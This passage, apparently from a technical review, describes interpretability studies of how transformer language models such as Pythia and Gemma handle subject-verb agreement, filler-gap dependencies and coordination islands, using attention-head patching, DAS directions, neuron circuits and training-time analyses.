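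Sufficiency is the average ODDS of the swap divided by the effect of a complete change. The division corrects for ODDS tending to be higher in more confident models. Because the gaps for base and source sentences are equal and opposite, the average gap is zero at a sufficiency of 50%, and the model favours the source's verb on average only above that.

### One head and one dimension inside it

Yao and colleagues scored all 128 heads of the fully trained Pythia-1B at the last word before the verb. Head 7 of layer 13 has the largest effect (they count layers and heads from 0, so this is the fourteenth of 16 layers). Averaging its output lowers the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, a necessity of 67%. Swapping its output moves the gap to −1.25, a sufficiency of 68%. Head 2 of layer 15 is next at 14%, and no other head reaches 7%.

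With a gap of 1.15, the correct verb is still about three times as likely as the wrong one, because other parts of the model also carry number. A necessity of 67% therefore does not mean that the model gets two thirds of the verbs wrong.

The head takes its information mainly from the subject and partly from the preposition. When Yao and colleagues swapped what the head copied from one position at a time, the swap at the subject had about twice the effect of the swap at the preposition, and swaps at other positions had almost none. Some information about the subject's number must therefore have reached the preposition first, much like the two-stage route that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70M.

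Before W_O, the head's output has 256 entries. Yao and colleagues used DAS to train a single direction in this space, then tested the direction and its complement (the other 255 dimensions) separately:

| Part of the head's output | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| The trained direction | 71% | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −5% | −3% |

W_O maps each direction in the head's output to a fixed direction in the residual stream. So if one dimension of that output carries the head's whole contribution, the head also writes number along a single direction at the last word. This links the two kinds of account, because the head moves the number information and the direction encodes it.

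The last row of the table is the complement control. Swapping the complement changes the gap by only a few percent, whereas the change would be large if the direction relied on a dormant pathway. Apart from this direction, the 256 dimensions therefore contain very little that affects agreement. The small change from the complement also explains why the direction scores slightly higher than the whole head. Yao and colleagues tested the direction on new pairs from the training template, so this result does not show whether it works for new nouns or other constructions.

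They also found that one dimension was enough in each layer of the residual stream, but the direction appeared to change from layer to layer. They attribute this to MLPs, which add more information about number along the way. Suppose that a plural activation differs from its singular counterpart by (1, 0) after one layer, and that the next MLP adds (0, 1) for plural nouns only. The difference is now (1, 1), 45 degrees from the old direction. Swapping along (1, 0) would still transfer the first entry but not the second, which the MLP added. A direction trained in one layer can therefore lose some of its effect in the next, even though number is still a single variable.

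### Eighteen neurons and one head

The MLPs matter for storing number at the subject and for choosing the verb, so Yao and colleagues also looked for the neurons involved, where a neuron is one of the 8,192 internal values of an MLP. They ranked neurons by multiplying each one's activation by an estimate of how strongly the gap responds to it. They also used the DAS directions to find neurons whose output along the next layer's number direction differs between singular and plural subjects. This gave 21 candidates, and they removed three that made little difference.

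The resulting circuit has ten neurons at the subject in layers 1 to 12, head 7 of layer 13, and eight neurons at the last word in layers 14 and 15. Its necessity is 78% and its sufficiency 83%. For the whole region they searched, which contains the same head and about 115,000 neurons, necessity is 83% and sufficiency 88%. They also left the circuit alone and replaced the activations of all other neurons in the region with their activations on random sentences. The gap was 3.68 when the random sentence's subject had the same grammatical number and 3.54 when it had the opposite number, so those neurons carry little information that affects agreement.

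The ten neurons at the subject detect plurals. Across 447 pairs of nouns, their average activations were between 1.0 and 3.6 for plural nouns and close to zero for singular ones. They were also close to zero for words that are not nouns. This fits Solinsky and Pakhomov's view that Pythia-70M marks plural and treats singular as the default. But at the last word, some neurons respond only to singular subjects. One of them promotes *is*, *was* and *has*, so the model has turned the absence of a plural mark into an active signal for a singular verb.

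Of the eight neurons at the last word, three favour the correct verb and five work against it. Replacing those five with their averages widens the gap by 25%. Yao and colleagues kept these neurons because they wanted to describe what the model does, even where this lowers the circuit's score.

The circuit probably doesn't compute the number information it carries. The search left out the layer-0 MLP because averaging its output at the subject made the model much worse at predicting the verb. Averaging the layer-5 MLP's output had almost no effect. Yao and colleagues suggest that the layer-0 MLP may construct the number information. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found features in the first MLP that lead to plural verbs when activated on singular nouns.

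Although Yao and colleagues built the circuit from sentences with prepositional phrases, it also works on others:

| Sentences | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (*The guard near the doctors*) | 83% |
| Same template, 13 new subject nouns | 82% |
| Same template, 36 other pairs of verb forms | 85% |
| Subject relative clause (*The guard that liked the doctor*) | 89% |
| Object relative clause (*The guard that the doctor liked*) | 80% |
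| 80 sentence openings from Wikipedia | 82% |
| Adverb before the verb (*The guard near the doctors often*) | 42% |

The exception is the adverb, where swapping the circuit reaches only 42%, too little to make the model favour the source's verb on average. Adding adjectives or an opening phrase has no such effect, so length is not the problem. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last word may work only directly after a noun phrase. Number might still reach *often*, with different neurons using it there. That would fit Finlayson and colleagues' finding that an adverb between subject and verb changes where the effects of single neurons appear.

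They do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism for agreement. They added some neurons by hand and stopped pruning when the result seemed good enough, so a smaller or better circuit may exist. The circuit also leaves out head 2 of layer 15 and the neurons at the preposition, both of which carry some number information.

### The route changed during training

Pythia-1B learned agreement by step 2,000, but it used different heads then than it did later. The table shows the lower of the necessity and sufficiency scores for each of three heads. The last column shows how many of the top-ranked neurons at the subject are needed for both scores to reach 50%.

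| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 | Subject neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

During this time, accuracy stayed high and the agreement gap rose only from 3.21 to 3.48, so measuring behaviour alone would not have shown that the main route had changed.

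Of the 21 neurons needed at the subject at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set. To find out which head these neurons feed, Yao and colleagues swapped a neuron's activation, then repeated the swap while holding fixed what one head copied from that position. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, most of the relevant neurons worked through head 7 of layer 15. Later they worked through both that head and head 7 of layer 13, and by the end they worked mainly through the layer 13 head.

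A direction trained at the subject in an early layer could miss this change, because swapping it alters the number that later heads copy, whichever heads they are. Directions trained in every layer should show the change indirectly. Swaps at the subject should lose most of their effect after layer 13 if heads in that layer copy the number, but stay effective for longer if the copying happens in layer 15. Even then, the grid of layers and positions would not show which of the eight heads in a layer copies the number.

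Results from the ten Pythia-410M models make it even harder to single out one head as "the agreement head". All ten had learned agreement by step 2,000, with a median accuracy of 96.9%, but in six of them a different head was leading by the end of training. Two of these six had sudden setbacks in training, which may have contributed to the change. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three models, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. None of the ten models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

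At the end of training, the highest-scoring head differed from model to model, with scores ranging from 32% to 88%. In three of the ten models it scored below 50%, so even then it was not "the" agreement head. A label such as "head 7 of layer 13" therefore identifies a part of one model at one point in its training. Most of the models do share a broader pattern, in which a few late heads carry grammatical number and the count of subject neurons needed falls from several hundred to a few dozen or fewer.

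Yao and colleagues do not know why the route changes. They suggest that the early circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful, then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one.

### Attention patterns are a poor guide to the route

Simply looking for heads that attend to the subject would have led to the wrong head in Google's Gemma 2B. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched the output of every head at the last word of CausalGym sentences with a relative clause, where the next word is a present or past form of *be* or *have*. The head with the largest effect, head 7 of layer 13 (coincidentally the same label as the one in Pythia-1B), attends broadly to the whole sentence. The head with the second largest effect, in layer 17, focuses on the subject noun.

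A head can carry the subject's number without attending to the subject if other words already contain that number. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that, in sentences with a relative clause, the word *that* and the verb inside the clause receive information from the subject in the middle layers.

They also found a single direction for number in the output of head 7. This direction is the top component from principal component analysis (PCA), and it separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural ones. They did not train it to change the verb, so the main objection to DAS does not apply.

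Much of the next step depends on one neuron in the MLP of the same layer. The dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. The neuron promotes *are* and *were* when its value is positive, and *is*, *has* and *was* when it is negative. In Gemma, each layer's MLP runs after the attention heads and receives their output. In Pythia, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so the first neurons that can receive the output of a head in layer 13 are in layer 14, where the circuit's verb-choosing neurons begin.

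To test whether the direction has a causal effect, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added it to the head's output or subtracted it. This changed the number of the predicted verb even in Spanish sentences, although they had found the direction in English ones. Steering like this is weaker evidence than a swap. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B have similar heads in other layers. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement heads that are partly shared across 29 languages.

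A head can also attend to the subject for reasons unrelated to grammar. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) sorts heads by what they attend to and notes that many favour the first word, *Alice*, regardless of sentence structure. Because *Alice* is also the subject, the attention pattern alone cannot show whether a head responds to the word's position or its grammatical role. The paper does not regard its classification as conclusive.

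Timkey and Linzen's experiment on GPT-2 gives mixed evidence that particular heads carry information about the subject. They used 48 sentences such as *The flower by the bed is*, where the next word *blooming* fits the flower and *made* fits the bed. On their scale, 1 means that the model continues as if *flower* were the only noun, and 0 as if *bed* were. GPT-2 normally scored 0.94. When they forced four heads that usually attend from verbs to subjects to look only at *bed*, it still scored 0.72. Four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of their simulations, too many to conclude that the chosen heads play a special role. On a second measure, which covers all possible next words, random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of simulations.

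This is compatible with Yao and colleagues' results because the two studies test different steps. Timkey and Linzen changed attention at the verb, when the model had already read *is*, and measured what came next. Attention at that point comes too late to affect the verb's number. The head in Pythia-1B works one word earlier and helps choose between *is* and *are*.

Besides redundancy, Timkey and Linzen suggest that the heads may have been important earlier in training and kept their attention patterns. This is plausible because one head in Pythia-1B went from being the most important head in the agreement circuit to having almost no effect during training. It would be better evidence if such a head still attended to subjects after losing its influence.

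### Cutting the link and replacing the attractor

In a very small model, agreement can depend on a single attention link from the verb's position to the subject. Sharma and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on artificial agreement sentences. Each sentence had a subject, up to three prepositional phrases whose nouns were randomly singular or plural, and a marker in place of the verb. The models were over 99% accurate however many phrases there were. When the researchers blocked the marker from attending to the subject in the second layer, accuracy fell to chance in three of four models trained from different seeds. The fourth also used the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed when they blocked the link in both layers.

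Pythia-1B still favours the correct verb when researchers replace the output of its main head with an average. The small model is much more fragile because it has only two heads and the artificial sentences contain none of the extra cues to number found in ordinary English. The experiment on the small model therefore shows that agreement can depend on one link, but not that it usually does. It also shows that models can learn different routes even when they have only two heads.

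Sharma and colleagues contrast directions that researchers can decode with attention that the model uses. The subject's number is both decodable and carried by attention. A probe could read it from the small models with at least 99% accuracy, and blocking the link is harmful because it keeps the number from reaching the marker. The contrast is stronger in their bracket task, where erasing directions for nesting depth had little effect on accuracy. But they found those directions in last-layer activations, after all attention has taken place, so erasing them there cannot show whether they help direct it. When the researchers removed the directions found by their probes from the vectors that determine attention weights, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from about 0.98 normally. A subspace can therefore be important because it determines where a head attends, even if erasing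 it elsewhere seems harmless.

If the relevant heads take number mainly from the subject, replacing the activation at an attractor should matter much less. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, made this replacement at several points in training, using activations from matched control sentences. It raised the score for the correct verb by only 0.020 at step 256 and 0.022 at the end of training. At step 256, the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues studied still preferred singular verbs after every subject. An effect that is about the same size before and after a model learns agreement probably has little to do with the mechanism it learns.

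Attractors can still cause errors, as they do in the fully trained Pythia-1B, because a small average effect may be enough to change the verb when its two forms are almost equally likely. The effect probably also depends on the layer. In *The author near the senators*, the attractor is the last word before the verb, so in late layers its activation contains the number of *author* as well as *senators*. Replacing this late-layer activation with one from a sentence with the same subject would preserve most of the information needed for the verb.

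## Filler-gap dependencies: whether seven constructions share one variable

For agreement, a model has to carry one of two values from the subject to the verb. Filler-gap dependencies are similar. In *I know what the lion*, the filler *what* needs a gap later in the sentence, so the model has to keep track of it until it reaches a place where the gap can go. There is no filler to track in *I know that the lion*. Desai and Nair represent this difference with the variable FILLER_PRESENT.

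English has many constructions with a filler and a gap. Ozaki, Yurovsky and Levin, in *How well do LSTM language models learn filler-gap dependencies?* (2022), note that some linguists derive them all from one abstract operation, while others see a mixture of constructions, each with its own quirks. A language model could also work either way. If it uses one variable for every kind of filler, a direction found in questions should also work in relative clauses.

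### The seven constructions

Boguraev and colleagues tested this with seven constructions. Each pair has one input with a filler and one without:

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Expected next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question after *know* | I know *who* the man liked | I know *that* the man liked | full stop / him |
| Embedded question after *wonder* | I wonder *who* the man liked | I wonder *if* the man liked | full stop / him |
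| Main-clause question | *Who* did the man like | Did the man like | question mark / him |
| Restrictive relative clause | The boy *who* the man liked | The boy *and* the man liked | was / him |
| Cleft | It was *the boy* that the man liked | It was *clear* that the man liked | full stop / the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | *Who* the man liked | *That* the man liked | was / it |
| Topicalization | Actually, *the boy* the man liked | Actually, the man liked | full stop / the boy |

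A restrictive relative clause narrows down which person or thing a noun refers to. A cleft splits a statement into two clauses to emphasise one part of it, and a pseudo-cleft does the same with a question word (*Who the man liked was the boy*). Topicalization moves a phrase to the front to make it the topic.

The topicalization example is ambiguous. *Actually, the boy the man liked* could also continue with *was late*, which would make *the man liked* a relative clause without *who*. Both readings have a gap after *liked*, so the variable should have the same value. But a high score for topicalization may partly reflect how the model processes relative clauses, which are much more common.

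All the pairs stop right before the gap. At that point, the filler has not yet been linked to a gap and a gap is about to come, so a direction that works there could encode either fact. Longer sentences can separate the two.

### From the filler to the final word

Arora and colleagues followed one filler-gap task through the training of Pythia-1B. The sentence *My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of* can end at *of*, nine words after the filler *who*. If *that* replaces *who*, the sentence needs another word, such as *him*. The researchers looked at where in the sentence swaps had the largest effect.

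In the fully trained model, the effect appears at the first *the* and the main verb, *forged*, as well as at *who* and *of*. By step 2,000 of about 143,000, swaps worked at the filler, at *the* and at the last word, but they worked at the main verb only after step 10,000. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to move the information directly to where it is needed, then adds intermediate steps in the middle layers. Probes, which do not train on the model's output, largely picked out the same positions as DAS, so the pattern is probably not an artefact of DAS.

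The stop at *the* makes grammatical sense. After *My friend reported who*, the gap could come immediately, as in *who forged the painting*. The word *the* rules this out, so it is the model's first evidence that the gap comes later.

Within one construction, a single direction seems to be enough. In Pythia-1B, swapping activations along the difference in means came within 5% of the effect of replacing the whole activation on all six of CausalGym's filler-gap tasks. The coding error that lowered this method's scores on other tasks does not affect these six. The result is almost trivial in early layers, because the two inputs differ in only one word, such as *that* or *what*. It is more informative in later layers, where the information has reached other words. However, each task covers only one kind of sentence, so the six directions could all be different.

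### Moving a direction to another construction

Boguraev and colleagues looked for shared directions in Pythia-1.4B and found similar results in the 2.8B and 6.9B models. They wrote four templates for each construction. The filler is either animate (*who*, *the boy*) or inanimate (*what*, *the chair*), and the gap is either in the clause right after the filler or one clause further down. They trained some directions on a single construction and others on six, leaving out the seventh for testing.

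They also tested every direction on two controls. One is subject-verb agreement, with pairs such as *The boy that the man liked* (*is*) and *The boys that the man liked* (*are*). Both inputs in a pair contain a filler and a gap, so swapping a direction that encodes only the presence of a filler should have no effect.

The other control compares verbs that need an object with verbs that do not, as in *Yesterday that boy liked* (*him*) and *Last night some man ran* (full stop). The expected words are the same as for embedded questions, so a direction that only makes a full stop more likely than *him* could work here too. This control is informative only at the verb, because nothing earlier shows which kind of verb is coming.

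In single-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on filler-gap constructions than on either control at every position. This held even for constructions left out of training and for fillers of the other animacy. In two-clause sentences, it held at nearly every position.

How much the directions' scores drop on new material depends on the position. The average MAX ODDS values below are derived from Boguraev and colleagues' regression, for directions trained on six constructions. "New" means the construction left out of training.

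| Position | Trained construction, same animacy | New construction, same animacy | Trained construction, other animacy | New construction, other animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| *the* | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| Noun | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Verb | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

When animacy matches, directions keep about half of their effect on a construction they weren't trained on at the filler, just under two thirds at *the* and the noun, and 94% at the verb. The model's representations of the constructions therefore seem to become more alike closer to the gap. This is plausible because the fillers are quite different, with one a question word and another a whole phrase, and a direction trained at the filler may partly encode the difference between particular words, such as *who* and *that*.

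The high value at the verb is harder to interpret. In four of the seven constructions, a full stop is expected there, so part of the transfer could come from a direction that favours ending the sentence. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the directions had much less effect on the control with different kinds of verb.

At the filler, the noun and the verb, changing the animacy reduces the effect more than changing the construction does. If the direction encoded only that a filler still needs a gap, it should not matter whether the filler is *who* or *what*. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the lexical boost in human language processing, where hearing a sentence structure makes it easier to process again, especially if the words are also repeated.

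Their templates change more than just the filler, though. Inanimate sentences also use different verbs, such as *built* instead of *liked*, and the answer without a filler is usually *it* instead of *him*. Some of the loss could therefore come from directions that fit particular verbs or answers. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* also points out that some answers stay the same when animacy changes, so this is not a full test on new material. In that paper's stricter test, DAS directions for filler-gap dependencies generalised poorly to new words and templates.

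### Sources, sinks and frequency

Transfer is stronger between some constructions than between others. To describe the differences, Boguraev and colleagues treated the constructions as points in a network. The weight of the arrow from questions to clefts, for example, shows how well directions trained on questions work on clefts, relative to their effect on questions.

They then removed all arrows below a threshold weight, counted how many remained at each construction, and repeated this for a range of thresholds. Suppose a construction has three outgoing arrows with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, two of the three remain. If the thresholds start at zero, the area under a plot of the remaining share against the threshold is 0.6, the average of the three weights. The measure is therefore essentially average transfer. A construction with strong outgoing arrows is a source,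 and one with strong incoming arrows is a sink.

There was already reason to think that frequency would matter. Ozaki and colleagues had tested five filler-gap constructions in LSTMs, which learned embedded questions best and topicalization worst, and their performance correlated with how often each construction occurs in newspaper text. Boguraev and colleagues counted their constructions in 16,622 English sentences from the web and listed four properties of each:

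| Construction | Count | Filler | Subject and auxiliary inverted? | Comes under | Fronted for emphasis or topic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive relative clause | 504 | Question word | No | A noun | No |
| Embedded question (both kinds) | 308 | Question word | No | A verb | No |
| Main-clause question | 82 | Question word | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Cleft | 20 | Unpronounced | No | A verb | Yes |
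| Pseudo-cleft | 6 | Question word | No | Nothing | Yes |
| Topicalization | 6 | Phrase | No | Nothing | Yes |

Rarer constructions tended to be stronger sinks, and pseudo-clefts received especially strong transfer. More frequent constructions tended to be stronger sources, although this relationship was weak. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model develops robust mechanisms for frequent constructions because its training data contains many examples of them, and then uses those mechanisms to process similar but rarer constructions.

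Topicalization is an exception because it is rare but receives little transfer. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to its filler, a full phrase that makes it unlike the frequent constructions. Pseudo-clefts are equally rare but look much more like questions. Relative clauses are the opposite exception, since they are the most frequent construction but a weak source of transfer. They are the only construction embedded under a noun, and the grammar requires their fronting, whereas fronting in most of the rare constructions serves emphasis or topic.

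This account fits the results, but the evidence for it is thin. Six frequency counts, two of them based on six sentences each, can support only a rough trend, and the web sentences only approximate Pythia's training text. The account also depends on how fillers are classified. This scheme treats the filler in clefts as unpronounced, although the cleft template contains *the boy*, as the topicalization template does. If the filler in clefts were classified as a phrase, topicalization would no longer be unique.

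The regression on these properties has a similar problem. Transfer was stronger between constructions that come under the same kind of word, and at the verb the difference was about 4 points of MAX ODDS. But the three constructions that come under a verb are also three of the four whose expected answer is a full stop, so the effects of similar grammar and similar answers are hard to separate. Pseudo-clefts provide some evidence that similar answers don't fully explain transfer, since they receive strong transfer even though their expected answer is *was* and most of the others have a punctuation mark.

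### Across a clause boundary

Several clauses can separate a filler from its gap, as in *I know who the nurse said that the man liked*. If a model keeps one variable active throughout, a direction trained on sentences with one clause should also work in both clauses of this sentence. Boguraev and colleagues tested each direction trained on *I know who the man liked* at the matching position in each clause.

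The directions worked at *who*, *the* and *nurse*, then lost most of their effect at *said*. The effect stayed low at *that* and the second *the*, then recovered gradually and was clearly above chance at *liked*. The early success is unsurprising, because nothing up to *nurse* shows that a second clause is coming. Boguraev and colleagues point out that *said* belongs to a group of clause-introducing verbs that did not occur in the training sentences for these directions.

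They take the result as a sign that transfer across clauses is not strong, but the drop could have another cause. In the training sentences, the gap always comes right after the verb, so a direction trained there may encode "a gap comes next" instead of "a filler still needs a gap". At *said*, the filler still needs a gap, but the gap does not come next, so swapping values along a next-gap direction would change little. The model could still represent the unresolved filler along some other direction. Training directions at *said* and testing them at *liked* would help separate these possibilities.

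### A model trained on 100 million words

The Pythia models learned from far more text than any child hears. Desai and Nair ran a smaller version of the experiment on a model that had the same design as the smallest GPT-2 but was trained on the BabyLM corpus. This corpus has about 100 million words and includes conversations with children, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. Training went through the corpus ten times, but the main results cover only the first pass.

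They compared main-clause questions, which children hear often, with topicalization, which is almost absent from speech to children. These are the average MAX ODDS values at the end of the first pass:

| Directions trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Directions for topicalization kept 80% of their effect when applied to questions, while those for questions kept only 59% when applied to topicalization. Desai and Nair had predicted the opposite, because questions are much more frequent. They suggest that the model may develop a specialised representation for questions and use a more general one for topicalization, which is very rare in its training data. As in the larger models, transfer was stronger when animacy matched.

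The result conflicts more with the frequency prediction than with Boguraev and colleagues' network. Desai and Nair expected topicalization to benefit from other constructions, but in the network it receives surprisingly little transfer for such a rare construction. Weak transfer from questions to topicalization is therefore consistent with the larger models, but the strong transfer from topicalization to questions needs explaining.

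The difference between the two directions of transfer may also be temporary. It averaged only 0.57 over the first pass. Desai and Nair write that it disappears with further training, although in one figure caption they describe it as persisting and even growing slightly.

The effect on questions grew from about 0.8 after 1 million tokens to about 3 after 10 million, and passed 8 after roughly 50 million. According to Desai and Nair, 10 million tokens correspond to the language children hear between ages two and five, but infants are already sensitive to fillers and gaps at 18 months. They conclude that language models need much more data than children, and that children probably learn with some language-specific bias.

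This conclusion depends on what counts as a weak effect. Desai and Nair's thresholds, such as 8 for a strong mechanism, come from CausalGym's averages, which are not on the same scale as MAX ODDS. CausalGym's results for single tasks show a further problem with fixed thresholds:

- Pythia-14M has a DAS score of 5.50 on a task with the word *ever*, although it chooses the right word only 38% of the time.
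- Pythia-1.4B has a DAS score of 10.51 on the simplest filler-gap task, but its selectivity is only 1.85, and replacing the whole activation scores 3.69.

Desai and Nair report no control task to show how much of their scores DAS could have produced by itself. This matters most for topicalization, which is rare in the model's training data. Its score of 9.79 could mean either that the model reuses a general mechanism or that DAS found a way to force the answer.

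The growth over time is better evidence than any single score, because the model's design, the sentences and the method stay the same. Something relevant clearly develops between 1 million and 100 million tokens. But ODDS also rises when a model becomes more confident in its predictions, so a low score at 10 million tokens may partly reflect uncertainty about the next word, even if the model already keeps track of fillers.

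Ozaki and colleagues stress that a filler needs a gap and a gap needs a filler. The comparison is further limited because Desai and Nair tested only whether adding the filler's value makes the model expect a gap, not whether removing it makes the model expect an object again.

### The same heads in all seven constructions

Even perfect transfer in the residual stream would not show that two constructions share their whole mechanism. Suppose one attention head marks the presence of a filler at the verb in questions, and a different head does this in clefts. If both heads add (0, 1) to the residual stream when there is a filler and nothing when there is not, the activations at the verb differ along the same direction in both constructions. A direction trained on questions then works equally well on clefts, even though different heads supplied the information.

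Kumon and Yanaka therefore used activation patching to study individual attention heads and MLPs. They built sentences for the same seven constructions from a vocabulary of more than 4,000 words, and gave each construction several possible answers so that the results would not depend on a single word such as *him*.

In Pythia-1B, the same few heads had the largest effects at the last word in all seven constructions. These were heads 5 and 6 of layer 7 and head 2 of layer 9 (counting from 0). Together with the results for other components, this suggests the following sequence:

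1. In the early layers, MLPs at the filler encode its grammatical role.
2. In the middle layers, the heads copy this information to the verb, and the effect of patching the residual stream there rises sharply.
3. In the later layers, MLPs at the verb turn it into a prediction about the next word.

Control sentences such as *Paris is the capital of* and *Rome is the capital of* gave a different pattern, although the important words were a similar distance apart. The heads therefore do not simply copy whatever matters from earlier in the sentence. The main head for agreement in Pythia-1B is in layer 13, so the model also seems to move information about number in a later layer than information about fillers. Kumon and Yanaka found the same three heads when they patched 20 natural sentences with embedded questions, so the result is less likely to be due to their templates.

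Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 12B each also had a small set of heads that all seven constructions shared. These heads have different labels and tend to be earlier in the network. In the Gemma models, relative clauses had higher scores than the other constructions. The pattern is much less likely to be peculiar to Pythia because it also appears in Gemma, which a different organisation trained on different data.

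The constructions came to use this shared mechanism at different times in training. In Pythia-1B, the effects in the residual stream for embedded questions were close to their final level by step 4,000. The effects for pseudo-clefts, which are about 50 times rarer in the web sentences, were still below their final level at step 10,000. This fits the idea that frequency affects how quickly a model learns a construction, even if it ends up using the same heads for all of them.

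Shared heads alone do not prove a shared variable either. Each head's output in Pythia-1B has 256 dimensions, and a head could carry a question's filler along one dimension and a cleft's filler along another. Patching cannot detect this because it replaces all 256 dimensions at once, always with activity from the same construction.

Kumon and Yanaka's DAS directions for single heads are more informative here. They agreed fairly well with patching even on constructions left out of training, so the constructions seem to share directions inside the heads as well. It is unclear how general these directions are, because their effects were weaker on new vocabulary.

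### Why retraining can give a different answer

Another way to test for a shared mechanism is to teach a model one construction and see whether it improves on others. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) did this with LSTMs in *Generalizations across Filler-Gap Dependencies in Neural Language Models*. According to Desai and Nair, the researchers added examples of clefts or topicalization to the training data, then tested the networks on several constructions, including questions and sentences such as *Thomas was difficult to persuade*. The extra examples did not make the networks better at recognising fillers, gaps or islands in the other constructions.

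This seems to contradict the interventions, but LSTMs have no attention heads, so they may have learned something different from the transformers. The methods also differ, since an intervention tests whether a trained model represents two constructions in the same way, while retraining tests whether learning one construction helps the model learn the other.

A model can share a representation across constructions without passing that second test. It still has to learn that *who* introduces a filler in a question and that *the boy* does so in a cleft. It could use the same variable and the same heads for both, but more training on clefts would not teach it anything about *who*. Interventions skip the step of recognising the filler, because the swap sets the variable's value directly.

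The results by position fit this explanation. Directions transfer least at the filler, where the model has to recognise each construction by its own words, and most at the verb, where all seven constructions lead to a gap. The model also took longer to start using the shared heads for pseudo-clefts than for questions, which would be expected if it had to learn separately how each construction begins.

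The interventions may also overstate how much the constructions share. DAS can find directions that depend on particular words, whereas a retrained model has to improve on whole sentences without such help. This objection applies less to the patching results, because they involve no training. Those results are stronger evidence for a shared route from the filler to the gap than for a single direction that encodes every filler in the same way.

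## Islands: how extraction from coordinated verb phrases is blocked

In the seven constructions above, the model should predict a gap as soon as the verb could take one. Inside an island, a filler still needs a gap and the verb still lacks an object, but the grammar does not allow the gap there. *Causal Drawbridges* studies islands in coordination, where *and* or *or* joins two phrases of the same kind, called conjuncts.

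### The constraint and its exceptions

The coordinate structure constraint, which Ross (1967) proposed in *Constraints on Variables in Syntax*, has two parts. A whole conjunct cannot move, so *What sofa will he put the chair between some table and?* is ungrammatical. Part of a conjunct also cannot move out of it, which rules out *the lute which Henry plays and sings madrigals*. Moving the same phrase out of every conjunct is allowed, as in *what he baked and ate*.

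Ross already knew of exceptions to the constraint, such as *Here's the whisky which I went to the store and bought*. He suspected that they are not real coordination, because *went to the store and bought some whisky* can mean *went to the store to buy some whisky*. Changes that do not fit this meaning also make the extraction bad, as in *the whisky which I went to the store and have bought*. But Ross knew of no test for real coordination other than the constraint itself, so it is hard to treat any exception as evidence against the constraint.

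People's judgments are also more graded than a yes-or-no rule suggests. In *Islands Result from Clash of Functions*, Fergus, Belluck and colleagues (2025) wrote 46 sentences with two coordinated verb phrases and turned each into a question about the second verb's object. About 20 people rated each question from 1 (completely unnatural) to 7 (perfectly natural). Questions with *look down and see* averaged 6.29, *drive to the market and buy* 5.24, *cook dinner and read* 2.76 and *pick strawberries and write* 1.89.

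Fergus and colleagues attribute the differences to what speakers use these constructions for. A question makes one thing prominent, while *and* often presents two events as equally important, so these functions conflict. They should conflict less when the conjuncts describe a single complex event. Other participants judged whether each original sentence described one event or two, and their answers predicted the ratings of the questions but not those of the original sentences.

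Context also affects how people rate these questions. In *Combined Constructions Must be Compatible*, Fergus and Goldberg showed people a sentence such as *The team didn't win a prize and eat PIZZA to celebrate* before a question about what the team ate. The capitals raised the question's rating by 0.25 points on average, while capitalizing a word in the other conjunct lowered it by 0.31. These effects are small, but grammatical structure alone cannot explain them because the wording of the question stayed the same.

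Discourse function may not explain all islands. *Subject islands do not reduce to construction-specific discourse function* (2025) reports that moving a phrase out of a subject lowers ratings in questions, relative clauses and topicalization, although these constructions have different discourse functions. The paper attributes the effect to movement itself. Similar behaviour across constructions is also compatible with Fergus and Goldberg's account, because they assume that all of these constructions make the moved phrase prominent.

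### Comparing models with people

Boguraev and Mahowald, in *Causal Drawbridges*, compared these ratings with the wh-licensing score, a measure that Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018) introduced in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* It subtracts the filler's effect on the surprisal (S) of a gap from its effect on the surprisal of an object:

score = [S(object after *what*) − S(object after *that*)] − [S(gap after *what*) − S(gap after *that*)]

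If the input stops right after the second verb, *the* can stand for the start of an object and a full stop for a gap. Here are some invented surprisals in bits, where one bit more means half the probability:

| Input | *the* | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| I know that he looked down and saw | 1 | 8 |
| I know what he looked down and saw | 4 | 4 |
| I know that he hates art and loves | 1 | 8 |
| I know what he hates art and loves | 1.5 | 7.5 |

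The score for *looked down and saw* is (4 − 1) − (4 − 8) = 7 bits. For *hates art and loves*, it is (1.5 − 1) − (7.5 − 8) = 1 bit. A score of 0 would mean the filler does not affect whether the model predicts a gap.

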